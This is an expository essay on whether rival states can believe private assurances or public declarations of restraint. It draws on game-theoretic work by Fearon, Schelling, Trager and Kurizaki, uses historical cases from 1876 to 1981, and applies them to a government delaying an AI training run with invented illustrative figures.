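# Private Assurances and Public Declarations as Signals of Restraint Between Rival States

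## Promises of restraint and why rivals doubt them

States that compete in weapons or technology sometimes promise a rival restraint, meaning that they will not do something they could do and might gain from, such as building a weapon or training a more capable AI system. A private assurance is such a promise made to the rival in confidence, in speech or in writing. A public declaration is made openly, so that voters, allies and other states hear it too. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have studied when an adversary has reason to believe such statements, though most of them focused on threats of war rather than promises of restraint.

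Suppose a government decides to delay a large AI training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a new model, by a year. It thinks its rival is racing mainly out of fear of falling behind, and it hopes the rival will slow down too. That will happen only if the rival believes in the delay. The foreign minister could telephone her counterpart, or the president could announce the decision on television. Either way, the rival's analysts cannot observe the government's private deliberations, and they know that a government planning to start the run on schedule would say the same thing to get them to relax.

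A sincere state intends to keep its promise of restraint, while an opportunist would break it if that were to its advantage. If both are equally likely to make the promise, hearing it does not help a rival tell them apart. For example, a rival might initially think there is a 40 per cent chance that it faces a sincere state. Out of 100 governments in this position, 40 would be sincere and 60 opportunist. If 90 per cent of each group made the promise, 36 sincere governments and 54 opportunists would have made it. Sincere governments would therefore be 36 of the 90 that promised, which is still 40 per cent.

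If p is the prior chance that a state is sincere, s the share of sincere states that would send a message of restraint and o the share of opportunists that would, then a rival that has heard the message should put the chance of sincerity at ps / (ps + (1 − p)o). When s equals o, this is just p. Suppose that 40 of 100 governments are sincere and 36 of them promise restraint, but something about the promise deters opportunists, so that only 18 of the 60 make it. The chance that a government making the promise is sincere then rises from 40 per cent to two in three. Silence becomes informative too, because only 4 of the 46 silent governments are sincere, which is less than one in ten. But if the same thing deters sincere governments equally, so that only 30 per cent of each group makes the promise, the chance of sincerity falls back to 40 per cent. However painful a promise is to make, it gives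 a rival more reason to believe the government is sincere only if it deters opportunists more than sincere governments.

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gave the standard reason for expecting opportunists to speak as freely as anyone else. In his model one state chooses how much of a disputed good to seize, and a second state then fights or gives way. The first does not know how costly the second would find a war. Fearon lets the second state announce beforehand which interests it would fight for, and he finds that the announcement changes nothing. If the first state seized less after hearing some particular statement, the second would make that statement whether it meant to fight or not, and the first would therefore learn nothing from it. The seizure is as large as before and the risk of war is the same. (The result sets aside equilibria in which the first state picks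 among its demands at random.)

Fearon made this argument about threats, but it applies whenever every kind of sender wants the same reaction from the listener. That condition holds for the training run, because sincere and opportunistic governments both want the rival to slow down, and the opportunistic one may want it more.

A signal is a statement or act meant to change what another state believes about the sender. Fearon's announcement is cheap talk, a message that does not itself change the sender's options or payoffs. A costly signal directly imposes a cost on the sender, now or in some later event. In *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, the political scientist Robert Trager (2016) counts a message as costly if sending it costs 100 dollars. If the message is free to send but the receiver reacts by taking 100 dollars from the sender, game theorists still count it as costless, because the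 loss comes from the reaction. Trager adds that every model of cheap talk has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which nobody listens and so nobody has a reason to speak accurately.

### Threats and assurances

*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017) distinguishes a credible threat, which convinces an adversary that a state will fight if challenged, from a credible assurance, which convinces it that the state will not attack if left unchallenged. The two are often used together. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who also believes "And if you stop I won't". A promise of restraint in a race may come with no demand attached, which makes it closer to what scholars call strategic reassurance, an attempt to calm a fear that both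 sides share by persuading an adversary that one's intentions are benign.

Leaders can have reason either to exaggerate or to conceal their resolve, meaning their willingness to fight or bear costs over an issue. According to Fearon, states exaggerate it to win concessions or deter challenges, and they conceal it when showing it would leave them vulnerable, spoil a first strike or make them look like the aggressor. A leader who bluffs with a threat exaggerates his resolve, while one who gives a false assurance conceals it so that the other side will not prepare. François de Callières, a French writer on diplomacy, advised in 1716 that a threat should come just before the blow, so that its target would have no time to find allies. Trager observes that a state following this advice will mislead everyone until the last moment. Kydd and McManus use the 1938 crisis over the Sudetenland, the border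 region that Germany demanded from Czechoslovakia, to discuss false assurances.

Because of this reversal, findings about threats may not apply to promises of restraint. A rival that can tell when a state's threats are bluffs may still fail to spot a determined state that is talking softly. Cebul and colleagues argue that greater power also makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, and that powerful states therefore need a reputation for restraint. If this holds outside the coercive disputes they discuss, the country leading an AI race would find it hardest to convince others that it was pausing, even though its pause would matter most.

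Challenging a bluffer quickly exposes the bluff, but a government that breaks a promise of restraint by secretly continuing its training run may escape detection until it has the model. Schelling, in a passage that Cebul and colleagues quote, thought some assurances were hard to demonstrate in advance except through "a long past record" of keeping them. Rivals at the start of a race over a new technology have no such record.

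### Why public words should count for more

Schelling (1956) made the classic case for publicity in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He examined tying hands, which means arranging to suffer a loss if one later breaks a promise. Suppose a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer who wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than 16,000. Saying so achieves little, but he can make an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, and he need only show the seller the bet.

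Governments can seldom make bets of this sort, but they can pledge their reputation, which Schelling considered a potent way to commit oneself and sometimes the only way. The pledge works only if people know both what a negotiator first committed to and what he finally did, so it fails if either stays secret or nobody can observe the outcome. Schelling added that a negotiator who has no public of his own may therefore try to shut out his opponent's public.

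An audience cost is the penalty that people who heard a leader's commitment impose if the leader breaks it. Fearon lists domestic audience costs as one of five common ways to make an announcement costly, along with building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties and supporting troops in a foreign land. Those other four mostly signal readiness to fight, so they are of little use to a government that wants others to believe it will stand down. Domestic audience costs apply more easily to promises of restraint. In principle, voters can punish a president who promised a pause and broke it just as they can punish one who promised to fight and backed down, although theory alone cannot establish whether they would be as harsh. In a separate model of tying hands, Fearon works out how such penalties affect a crisis. Strictly speaking, an audience cost is a reaction by people who heard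 the commitment, and Trager notes that treating it as a direct cost in a model is a shorthand.

The standard expectation is that rivals will give weight to a leader's public promises of restraint, because somebody can punish the leader for breaking them, but none to private promises, because nobody else heard them.

Schelling's requirement that the outcome be observable also limits public declarations. Neighbours can usually see an army mobilise, but a training run happens inside a data centre, and if neither voters nor allies can tell whether it has begun, they cannot punish the government for starting it. A televised promise then has hardly more force than one made by telephone. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) argued that communicating a commitment, whether a promise or a threat, requires evidence as well as words. In one of his examples, a man holding a bear by the tail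 could let go safely if the bear could make a binding promise, but the bear would have to accept a penalty for breaking it or pull out its own teeth and claws. Schelling also cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who pointed out that a state might want to give foreign spies immunity, since they may be the only people who can convince the enemy that the state is not preparing a surprise attack. Neither example relies on a large audience to make restraint credible.

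### The puzzle of private diplomacy

States put a great deal of effort into private diplomacy, which would be wasted if private words were worthless. They maintained fewer than 200 diplomatic missions abroad in 1817 and more than 8,000 by 2016, when Trager published his review. He also reports that in British documents written between the Crimean War and the First World War, about half of the inferences drawn by the country's foreign policy elite came from diplomatic encounters. Officials therefore drew conclusions from what foreign diplomats told them, but the figure does not show whether those conclusions were right or how many concerned promises of restraint.

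In the autumn of 1876, Russia believed a private warning from Germany. Russia had asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied through diplomatic channels, as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. German voters did not hear this message, and Germany gave up nothing by sending it. Yet according to Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Russia from then on expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. A Russian diplomat later wrote that his government had dropped the idea of declaring war on Austria because of this warning from Bismarck, the German chancellor.

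In July 1914 the same kind of message failed. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threatening language or military measures against Serbia. Fearon recounts that German leaders gave such statements little weight because they knew Russia had a motive to exaggerate. On 18 July the German secretary of state had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". So privacy alone does not determine whether a rival believes a message. Both episodes also concern warnings that a state might fight.

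The best-known candidates for persuasive private assurances are the two cases in Yarhi-Milo's *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013): Richard Nixon's secret assurances to the Chinese leadership in 1972, and the secret talks between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the Oslo I Accord of 1993. Yarhi-Milo argues that such an assurance can persuade because it gives the rival a secret that would hurt the sender at home if revealed. She calls this an autonomous risk, meaning a danger, such as exposure, that the sender creates and cannot then control.

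Other explanations start from the relationship with the rival. Schelling pointed out that when the same two parties will negotiate again, each can stake its reputation with the other without a wider public. Fearon, too, makes an exception for states that deal with each other repeatedly in similar enough circumstances. Trager accepts that reputation matters in diplomacy but doubts that it explains 1876, when the Germans worried less about being caught in a bluff than about what Russia would do if it believed them. His own model rests on the opportunity cost of a message, which is what the sender gives up because the receiver believes the message and acts on it. He illustrates the general idea with a job applicant who can easily lie about flying experience but will have to fly the plane if the lie succeeds. A government that falsely promises restraint less obviously faces such a risk, since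 it usually gains when the rival believes it.

Earlier research on reassurance treated friendly words without costly signals as cheap talk. In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue that a state which keeps up a cooperative front while planning something hostile has to monitor its own people and restrict what they tell each other, which can badly damage the policy it is trying to hide. The harder the concealment, the more a rival can learn from the absence of hostile signs. On this account, how far a promise to delay training reassures a rival would depend heavily on how many engineers, suppliers and officials the government would have to keep quiet to break it.

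Several kinds of evidence bear on these disagreements. Formal models can show under what assumptions an opportunist would avoid a promise that a sincere state would make, but not how often those assumptions hold. Archives record what officials concluded from a conversation or speech at the time, though mostly in crises and mostly about threats. The history of arms restraint between 1962 and 1990 is closer to the training run, but there are few cases, and when a leader used both channels, it is hard to tell which one had an effect. Survey experiments can vary one detail at a time, but respondents are judging an invented dispute. Governments' statements on AI show what they have been willing to promise publicly and reveal much less about what they have told each other privately.

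## How a public declaration binds the state that makes it

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance. Two leaders confront each other in public, and at every moment each chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. Backing down hurts a leader more the longer the confrontation has lasted. A leader who never meant to fight therefore has reason to back down early, so each side learns something when the other persists. Fearon expected democracies to be better than autocracies at showing their intentions this way, which should make democracies fear each other less.

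Three years later, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader sinks costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops, that he cannot recover whatever happens next. A leader who ties his hands incurs audience costs only if he fails to follow through on a threat or commitment. In the equilibria of both models, leaders never bluff by sending such a signal and then backing down when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) qualified the finding that leaders never bluff. Mobilising troops both costs money and improves the odds of winning, so it sinks costs and ties hands at the same time, and in Slantchev's model some leaders do bluff.

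These models concern threats, but people have long used the same method to support promises of peace. Reiter (2025) notes in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that Greek city-states in the fifth century BCE swore oaths they would suffer for breaking. Oaths were sometimes not enough during the Peloponnesian Wars, so belligerents exchanged hostages, whom each side would kill if the other violated a peace agreement.

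Sunk costs are harder to adapt to promises of restraint. Mobilisation can separate resolved states from bluffers because a state that cares more about the disputed territory will spend more to get it. A state that promises restraint wants its rival to slow down, but opportunists want that too and would spend just as readily. The public may well also forget that its government is not training an AI model, because there is no confrontation to hold its attention as there is when its army faces an enemy across a border.

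### What a penalty does to a promise

An example with invented numbers shows how tying hands would work here. A rival thinks 40 per cent of states are sincere. The other 60 per cent are opportunists, each of which would gain between 0 and 10 units by breaking a promise of restraint, with the gains spread evenly across that range. If the rival believes the promise, it slows down. That is worth more than 10 units to any state that makes the promise, and an opportunist keeps the benefit even if it later breaks its word, so every state makes the promise.

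| Penalty for a breach | Chance of detection | Sincere states that keep the promise | Opportunists that keep it | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| 6 | Certain | 40 | 36 | 76% |
| 6 | One in two | 40 | 18 | 58% |

With no penalty, every opportunist breaks the promise. If voters and allies impose a penalty of 6 for breaking it, the 36 of the 60 opportunists that would gain less than 6 keep their word. If observers detect only half of all breaches, the expected penalty falls to 3 and only 18 opportunists keep their word. Of the 42 that break it, 21 escape notice. The penalty would then have to double to 12 to bring the share of kept promises back to 76 per cent, and observers may detect fewer than half of the breaches of an AI pause.

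More generally, let p be the share of sincere states, K the penalty, d the chance of detection and G the largest gain any opportunist could make. The share of promises kept is p + (1 − p)dK/G, as long as dK is no larger than G.

The penalty makes the promise more reliable but does not reveal which states are sincere. Every state makes the promise, so hearing it leaves the chance of sincerity at 40 per cent. The penalty also makes keeping the promise weaker evidence of sincerity. Without a penalty, only sincere states would keep the promise, so a rival that saw a state keep it could be sure the state was sincere. With a penalty of 6 and certain detection, 76 of 100 states keep it, and only 40 of those 76 are sincere, or about 53 per cent. This may not matter to a rival that needs only one training run delayed, but it matters a great deal to one deciding whether to dismantle its own programme,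 because the other 36 states would break the promise if a new government took office and nobody held it to its predecessor's word.

A penalty larger than the benefit of being believed would also deter opportunists from promising. Suppose the benefit were only 3, with the penalty still 6 and detection certain. An opportunist that would gain more than 3 by going ahead would rather do so openly than make the promise. Only 18 opportunists would join the 40 sincere states in promising, all 58 would keep their word, and the chance that a promising state was sincere would rise to 69 per cent. This is close to Fearon's result that nobody bluffs. In a race, though, being believed is likely to be worth a great deal.

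If states had to spend 6 to make the announcement, for example by cancelling a chip order and losing the deposit, they would all still make it, because being believed is worth more than 10. The money would be gone whether or not they kept the promise, so every opportunist would break it, and only 40 per cent of promises would be kept. Spending helps more when it also reduces what a state could gain by cheating. Demolishing a data centre does this, much as mobilisation in Slantchev's model changes what a state can expect from a war.

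### When a second listener helps

An audience can affect what a leader says even if it never punishes a broken promise. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, consider a speaker who knows which of two things is true and two listeners who do not. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the truth. Lying carries no penalty in itself, and the speaker's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each listener's response. In private, a listener can believe him only if he would not lose by telling that listener the truth, whichever thing is true. In public, both listeners can believe him if telling the truth would not leave him worse off overall in either case.

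Suppose a government is speaking to a rival government and to its own voters, and neither listener knows whether it plans to pause its training run. The figures below, also invented, show what the government gains when a listener knows its real plan rather than believing the opposite.

| Situation and real plan | With the rival | With voters | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, government plans to pause | +5 | −2 | +3 |
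| Race, government plans to go ahead | −3 | +6 | +3 |
| Shared fear of an accident, government plans to pause | +4 | −6 | −2 |
| Shared fear of an accident, government plans to go ahead | +1 | +2 | +3 |

In the race, the government would like the rival to think it is pausing and its voters to think it is pressing on, so neither can believe what it says in private. In public it has to tell both the same thing, and it then does better to be honest, whether it plans to pause or press on. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and one of their examples is a politician who wants the votes of both liberals and conservatives. They also describe one-sided discipline, in which a speaker would be honest with one listener even in private, and that listener's presence keeps him honest with the other. For example, a firm might exaggerate its strength to scare off a competitor, but not if its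 investors are also listening and it cares more about them.

In the second situation, the two governments fear an accident so much that each wants the other to know what it is doing. A private message to the rival works. But voters dislike a pause so strongly that a government planning one would deny it in public, so the rival learns nothing from its public statements. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They suggest that it could happen at summits and in treaty negotiations, where making every statement public might leave "only vacuous posturing". The voters object to the policy itself, which is different from imposing an audience cost because the government has broken no promise.

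In the model, therefore, public statements have no general advantage over private ones. If voters wanted a pause as much as the rival did, an opportunistic government would want both to believe it planned one, so addressing voters as well would not make its statement more credible. As cheap talk, a public declaration of restraint conveys more when it is somewhat unpopular at home, but not so unpopular that a sincere government would deny its own plan.

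A government may also prefer to say nothing. Suppose that in the race the rival already expects a pause and voters expect the government to press on. Silence is then worth 5 to a government that plans to pause and 6 to one that plans to go ahead, compared with 3 for either if it reveals its plan. Farrell and Gibbons expect a government in this position to refuse to speak in public, though it might still offer meaningless private statements. A rival that receives private assurances that a government will not repeat in public has some reason to suspect they are meaningless, although a sincere government afraid of its voters might also behave this way.

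In the two-state model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private would also be honest with both in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that this breaks down with three types of speaker, when private messages can sometimes convey information even though no public statement is credible. The exception may be relevant to governments because they have more than two options, such as slowing a programme without stopping it. In a laboratory test, Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed communication between a sender and the original receiver. The participants played an abstract game, so the result supports the general idea but does not indicate how a head of government would behave.

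### Whether privacy makes it easier to reciprocate

Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, models a crisis in which the threatening state and the threatened state both answer to a public at home. He accepts that a private threat is less credible but finds that it can be just as compelling as a fully credible public threat, because a leader who gives in secretly avoids the political consequences of being seen to give in.

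Publicity makes a threat more believable, but it also makes yielding more damaging to the leader who is threatened. Suppose he must choose between surrendering a strip of land and risking a war that he would count as a loss of 10. Surrender is a loss of 4 if nobody at home knows about the threat and 8 if his public watches him give in. He will yield to a private threat if he puts the chance of war above 40 per cent, but to a public threat only if he puts it above 80 per cent. A private threat that he thinks has an even chance of being genuine is therefore enough to make him yield.

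Kurizaki illustrates this logic with the Alaska boundary dispute between the United States and Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign affairs. In 1903, the two countries agreed to submit the dispute to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and a British judge. President Theodore Roosevelt let British leaders know privately that if the tribunal failed, he would have the line drawn where the United States claimed it. The British judge sided with the Americans on the main questions, and the tribunal decided by four votes to two. Britain could present this as a legal ruling rather than submission to a threat, although many Canadians were furious. The case shows how private pressure can leave a government room to retreat, but it is impossible to tell from the outcome alone how much Roosevelt's warning influenced the judge.

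Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, summarises Kurizaki's point as a reason for states to threaten privately, so that they do not arouse public feeling in the country they are threatening. A public promise of restraint is less likely to arouse such feeling and may even help the other leader. If he wants to slow down his own programme, he has to justify this to generals, companies and political opponents. He can cite a pause that the other side has announced publicly, but not one he knows about only in confidence.

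Kurizaki's argument becomes more relevant when the promise comes with a demand, such as an offer to pause only if the rival does the same. Opponents could then accuse the rival's leader of taking orders from abroad, and a private exchange would spare him that, at least until somebody discovers it. (Survey experiments have since examined how people judge secrecy.)

A rival that can save face needs less confidence in a promise before it reciprocates, but it may still need more than a private promise gives. Suppose that the rival gains 10 from mutual restraint and loses 10 if it slows down in response to a false promise, and that its leader loses another 4 at home if he reciprocates in public. He will then reciprocate a private promise only if he thinks it has more than a 50 per cent chance of being kept, and a public one only if he thinks the chance is above 70 per cent. In the earlier illustration,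 states kept 40 per cent of promises that carried no penalty and 76 per cent of those with a penalty of 6, so he would reciprocate the public promise but not the private one. If observers caught only half of all breaches, states would keep 58 per cent of public promises, and he would reciprocate neither. Secrecy compels a rival in Kurizaki's model partly because yielding is a way to avoid war, whereas a rival that reciprocates restraint takes on a new risk of falling behind.

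### What binding costs the sender

A state that ties its hands loses the freedom to change its mind. Reiter argues that leaders value this freedom so highly that they mostly avoid tying their hands, contrary to what Schelling and others believed about the Cold War. He reasons that a binding commitment to fight could drag a country into the wrong war, with consequences too severe to risk, especially with nuclear weapons. He therefore expects governments to make commitments that leave them a way out.

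Reiter writes about commitments to fight, but a state that promises restraint faces a different danger. It may be held to a pause after learning that its rival has carried on. It can protect itself by making the pledge conditional, for example by promising to pause only as long as its rival does. But an opportunistic state can use the same condition as an excuse to resume, by claiming to have evidence of cheating that it cannot publish. Making the pledge safer for a sincere state therefore tends to weaken the penalty that made it believable.

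Public commitments can also obstruct negotiation. In *Pre-negotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar (2005) studied negotiators who promise their own constituents a certain result before talks begin. A negotiator who would suffer politically for accepting less gains leverage, so each side is tempted to make such a promise. If both would suffer about equally for breaking their promises, they both promise more than they can get and end up worse off than if neither could have committed publicly. For example, if two governments each vow to secure at least 60 per cent of a jointly agreed limit on computing power, their demands total 120 per cent, and at least one must break its vow or the talks will end without a deal.

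In a later model, presented in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009) found that war becomes an equilibrium outcome when both sides use public commitments for leverage. This can happen even if each side already knows everything about the other, so that neither has anything to signal. They see this as a reason to negotiate in secret. A government that announces only its own pause avoids this problem because it is not claiming a share of anything, but the problem arises if it also announces what it must receive in return.

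### Whether audiences punish at all

Critics of Fearon's theory mainly object that leaders seldom make the kind of pledge it requires and that publics do not punish them as it predicts. Critics who looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 found hardly any. They concluded that leaders think it unwise to make threats they cannot back out of, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches the leader's earlier statements. Voters also care about their country's honour and reputation for resolve, whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat.

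These objections probably apply even more strongly to promises of restraint. A leader who backs down from a threat may look weak, but one who breaks a promise of restraint, for example by building a new weapon, can say he did it to protect the country, and voters who worry about national strength may be pleased. Penalties would then have to come from people who wanted the restraint for its own sake, or from allies and other states that had relied on it.

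Defenders of the theory reply that cautious wording is evidence for audience costs, because leaders would not bother to hedge if they could break clear pledges without penalty. They add that if leaders avoid breaking clear pledges for fear of punishment, historians will find few cases of punishment. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that rivals will seldom hear pledges strong enough to trigger audience costs. Rivals would have to examine the wording, because a promise not to train any model above a stated size before a stated date leaves fewer excuses than a promise to proceed responsibly. In the earlier illustration, if observers detect half of all breaches and audiences accept the leader's excuse in half of those cases, the expected penalty falls from 3 to 1.5. States would then keep 49 per cent of their promises, compared with 40 per cent if there were no penalty.

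## How a private message can inform through what the sender gives up

Germany risked no penalty from voters when it privately warned Russia in 1876, but the warning was still dangerous. Both governments understood that a disappointed Russia might seek an alliance with France, which Germany had fought six years earlier. Trager quotes a circular in which Bismarck worried that even a tacit threat could lead the tsar into "flawed resolutions and alliances". A Franco-Russian alliance would have harmed Germany whether or not Germany went on to fight for Austria-Hungary.

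The tsar had expected Germany to guarantee its neutrality. If Germany had cared little about Austria-Hungary, its best choice would have been to give the guarantee and keep his friendship. Instead it sent a message that put the friendship at risk, and that risk persuaded the Russians that Germany cared a great deal. Russia did not ally with France until about 15 years later, after several further quarrels, but Germany could not have known that when it sent the message.

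A German guarantee of neutrality would also have been a private assurance, and by the same reasoning the tsar could probably have believed it. If Germany had secretly meant to defend Austria-Hungary, it would have wanted above all to deter a Russian attack, and a false promise to stay out would have encouraged one. In an arms race, an opportunist usually has no such reason to avoid a false promise.

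### Why a rival may believe a threat that costs nothing

In Trager's model of such warnings, one state (the deterrer) does not want another (the target) to do something, such as occupy a piece of territory. Each state knows how bad a war would be for itself but can only guess how bad it would be for the other. The deterrer starts by either making a threat or acquiescing, and both messages are cheap talk.

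The target then decides whether to take the disputed action and whether to prepare for war by arming, mobilising or finding an ally. Preparation burdens the target even if peace holds, but it improves its chance of winning a war. Finally, each state decides whether to attack, and war breaks out if either does.

In many earlier models, the target could only stand firm or back down. A deterrer could bluff safely because it could back down if the bluff failed. In Trager's model, a bluff may provoke the target into preparing, and once it has prepared, the target may decide to attack. This risk is a greater deterrent to a state that would suffer greatly from war than to one that is willing to fight over the issue anyway.

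Leaders have reacted to threats in this way. When John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev met in Vienna in June 1961, each threatened to escalate if the other did not accept his terms over Berlin, and neither gave way. Khrushchev later approved most of a plan by the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, to tie down American resources elsewhere, and Kennedy began to think more seriously about a nuclear first strike.

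In Trager's worked example, the target initially sees a 14 per cent chance that the deterrer would fight over the issue. Out of every 100 deterrers, about 46 make a threat, including the 14 or so that would really fight. After a threat, the target therefore raises its estimate to 31 per cent, and if it hears no threat, it lowers the estimate to zero. Without a threat the target never backs down. With one it backs down 66 per cent of the time, and otherwise it prepares and goes to war. Most of the threats are bluffs, yet the target takes them seriously enough to give way two times in three. (Some of the war costs printed with the example do not fit its other payoffs, but Trager also proves more generally that free threats can influence a target in this way.)

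The target learns nothing from a private threat if preparing for war would not change how it fared in one. Every deterrer would then make a threat, because it might win a concession and carries no risk. Threats can also fail to inform if the target can arm itself so cheaply and so well that no deterrer would dare to attack. The target would then arm and take the disputed action anyway, so even a determined deterrer would gain nothing by revealing its intentions.

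This mechanism also works in public, because a target's preparations hurt the deterrer as much after a speech as after a confidential conversation. Trager suggests that George W. Bush may have conveyed resolve when he publicly called Iran part of an "axis of evil", because Iran could respond by frustrating American aims in Iraq. The model therefore explains how a private message can be informative, but it gives no reason to prefer one to a public message, which may also carry audience costs.

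The model also does not show that states actually listen, because it always has a babbling equilibrium too, in which messages are ignored. Trager thinks case studies offer the best hope of telling which equilibrium is closer to reality, since documents sometimes show whether leaders changed their minds after a threat. The documents from 1876 do, but one case cannot show how often threats change leaders' minds.

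### When a rival can believe in restraint

In the worked example, a deterrer that makes no threat completely convinces the target that it will not fight. The target can believe this because the deterrer has given up a 66 per cent chance of getting its way. A state willing to fight would rather have tried for the concession.

That is a narrow kind of restraint, since the deterrer only lets the target do as it likes on one issue. The threats in Trager's model also contain an assurance that the deterrer will not attack if the target complies. But the model does not test whether the target should believe this assurance, because Trager assumes that every deterrer prefers peace once it gets its way.

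A determined state may also keep quiet to catch its rival unprepared. Trager illustrates this with Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq. If Israel had threatened to bomb the reactor unless Iraq stopped building it, Iraq would most likely have mobilised its air defences instead of complying. Israel would then have had to accept the reactor or attack an opponent that was ready for it. Trager calls some wars that begin this way diplomatically avoidable. The target would have given in if it had known that the other state was serious, but the other state thought compliance too unlikely to risk a warning.

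Whether silence is reassuring depends largely on how likely it seems that the target will resist. Trager's simulations, in which the target always starts with an estimate of 14 per cent, show this.

| How likely the target seems to be to resist | Estimate after a threat | Estimate after no threat |
|---|---|---|
| So likely that no deterrer threatens | – | 14% |
| Likely | 49% | 13% |
| Less likely (worked example) | 31% | 0% |
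| Less likely still | 26% | 0% |

When the target seems likely to resist, the most determined deterrers attack without warning. Slightly less determined ones make threats and mean them, others bluff, and the least determined neither threaten nor attack. Because both the most and the least determined stay silent, silence lowers the target's estimate of the chance that the deterrer will fight by only one percentage point. When the target seems more likely to yield, determined deterrers prefer to threaten, so only states that will not fight stay silent.

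The same reasoning applies to a government deciding what to tell its rival in private about a large AI training run. Suppose the rival will believe what it hears. It will relax if it hears that the run has been postponed, but if it hears that the run is going ahead, it may either give up the race or speed up. The invented figures below show what each reaction is worth to the government.

| Message and the rival's reaction | Government plans to go ahead | Government plans to pause |
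|---|---|---|
| Promises a pause, rival relaxes | +4 | +4 |
| Says it will go ahead, rival gives up | +10 | +5 |
| Says it will go ahead, rival speeds up | −5 | −10 |

A government that plans to go ahead does better by saying so if the chance that the rival will give up is above 60 per cent. A government that plans to pause would be in a weak position if the rival sped up, so it would pretend to be going ahead only if that chance were above 93 per cent. Between 60 and 93 per cent, both kinds of government tell the truth, and the rival can believe a private promise to pause. Below 60 per cent, both would promise to pause, so the rival learns nothing from the promise. Above 93 per cent, both would claim to be going ahead.

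A rival far behind and short of chips might well quit if it hears that the leader is pressing on. A rival close behind seems more likely to speed up, and an opportunist would then do better to promise restraint and break its word. What the sender gives up by making a private promise is therefore least likely to make the promise credible when the race is close.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, notes that formal models of reassurance consistently show that states with the most ambitious aims pursue them at once, even if this provokes damaging opposition. Such states may not bother with deception, so the recipient of a promise of restraint can rule out the most extreme kind of opponent, but not a more patient one that will cooperate until it is strong enough to stop.

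### Asking for less

Trager's book *Diplomacy* (2017) describes four ways private messages can change beliefs, besides the reputation for honesty studied by the political scientist Anne Sartori. One is the risk of a breach in relations, which explains the warning of 1876. The others are the scope of a state's demands, its support for a weaker state, and a diplomatic approach to another power. Reviewers discuss these mechanisms, and Trager replies, in Maddux, Hall and colleagues (2020), *Roundtable XI-16*.

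A large demand can convey resolve because the state making it may lose a compromise it could have had. In 1859 the Italian kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia carried out military operations near the Austrian border while seeking a secret alliance with France. Diplomats suggested that Austria pull its troops back while Piedmont demobilised. Austria privately refused and insisted that Piedmont demobilise first. According to Trager, this convinced others that Austria would fight for its larger demand.

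A government could make a private assurance informative by asking for less than it might get. For example, a government that offers to halve its planned spending on computing power if its rival does the same gives up the chance of persuading the rival to stop altogether. The rival can reasonably infer that the government would accept the compromise. But the offer does not show that the government would keep its side of the bargain, because an opportunist would also be glad to see its rival's spending halved.

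A modest demand may also encourage the rival to ask for more. Trager argues that Britain's initial concessions in 1938 led German leaders to expect greater ones, and Germany did then increase its demands. Sartori points out in Maddux and colleagues that Trager infers what German leaders believed from what they did next. Trager replies that expectations are self-fulfilling in some situations. If governments regard every concession as weakness, only weak governments will make concessions, but a concession can sometimes be an attempt at mutual benefit if governments are ready to see it that way.

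### Giving up one issue to gain another

A state can make a limited assurance more credible by combining it with a demand on a different issue. At the Vienna meeting in 1961, Kennedy wanted to convince Khrushchev that the United States would make no concessions over Berlin. He told him, "We are not now talking about Laos", although the two sides also disagreed over Laos. In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager models a state that may be willing to fight over two issues, only one of them, or neither.

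In his worked example, the other side initially sees a 60 per cent chance that the state would fight over any given issue. If the two issues are Berlin and Laos, and the state says that only Berlin is worth fighting for, the other side becomes certain that the state would fight over Berlin but not over Laos. It therefore gives way on Berlin and holds firm on Laos. The admission about Laos is believable because the sender gives up any chance of a concession there by making it.

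A state that would fight over both issues says so, and the other side then concedes both 64 per cent of the time. But a state that would fight over neither makes the same claim, because admitting the truth would gain it nothing. Because both make this claim, hearing it raises the other side's estimate of the chance that it faces a state willing to fight unless it gets both issues only from 36 to 69 per cent. In this equilibrium, a state can credibly disclaim one issue while pressing the other, but no state disclaims both.

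For example, a government might privately tell its rival that it will not build AI systems for cyberattacks but will insist on continued access to advanced chips. This would be more believable than a general promise of restraint if the government valued the concessions it might have won by threatening to build such systems. However, Trager's model leaves out surprise. The rival in the model cannot prepare for war, so a state gains nothing by making it feel falsely secure. A government that secretly wanted to build the systems it had promised not to build would have a reason to mislead its rival in this way, and it might also get the chips.

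### What an ally or a third state can reveal

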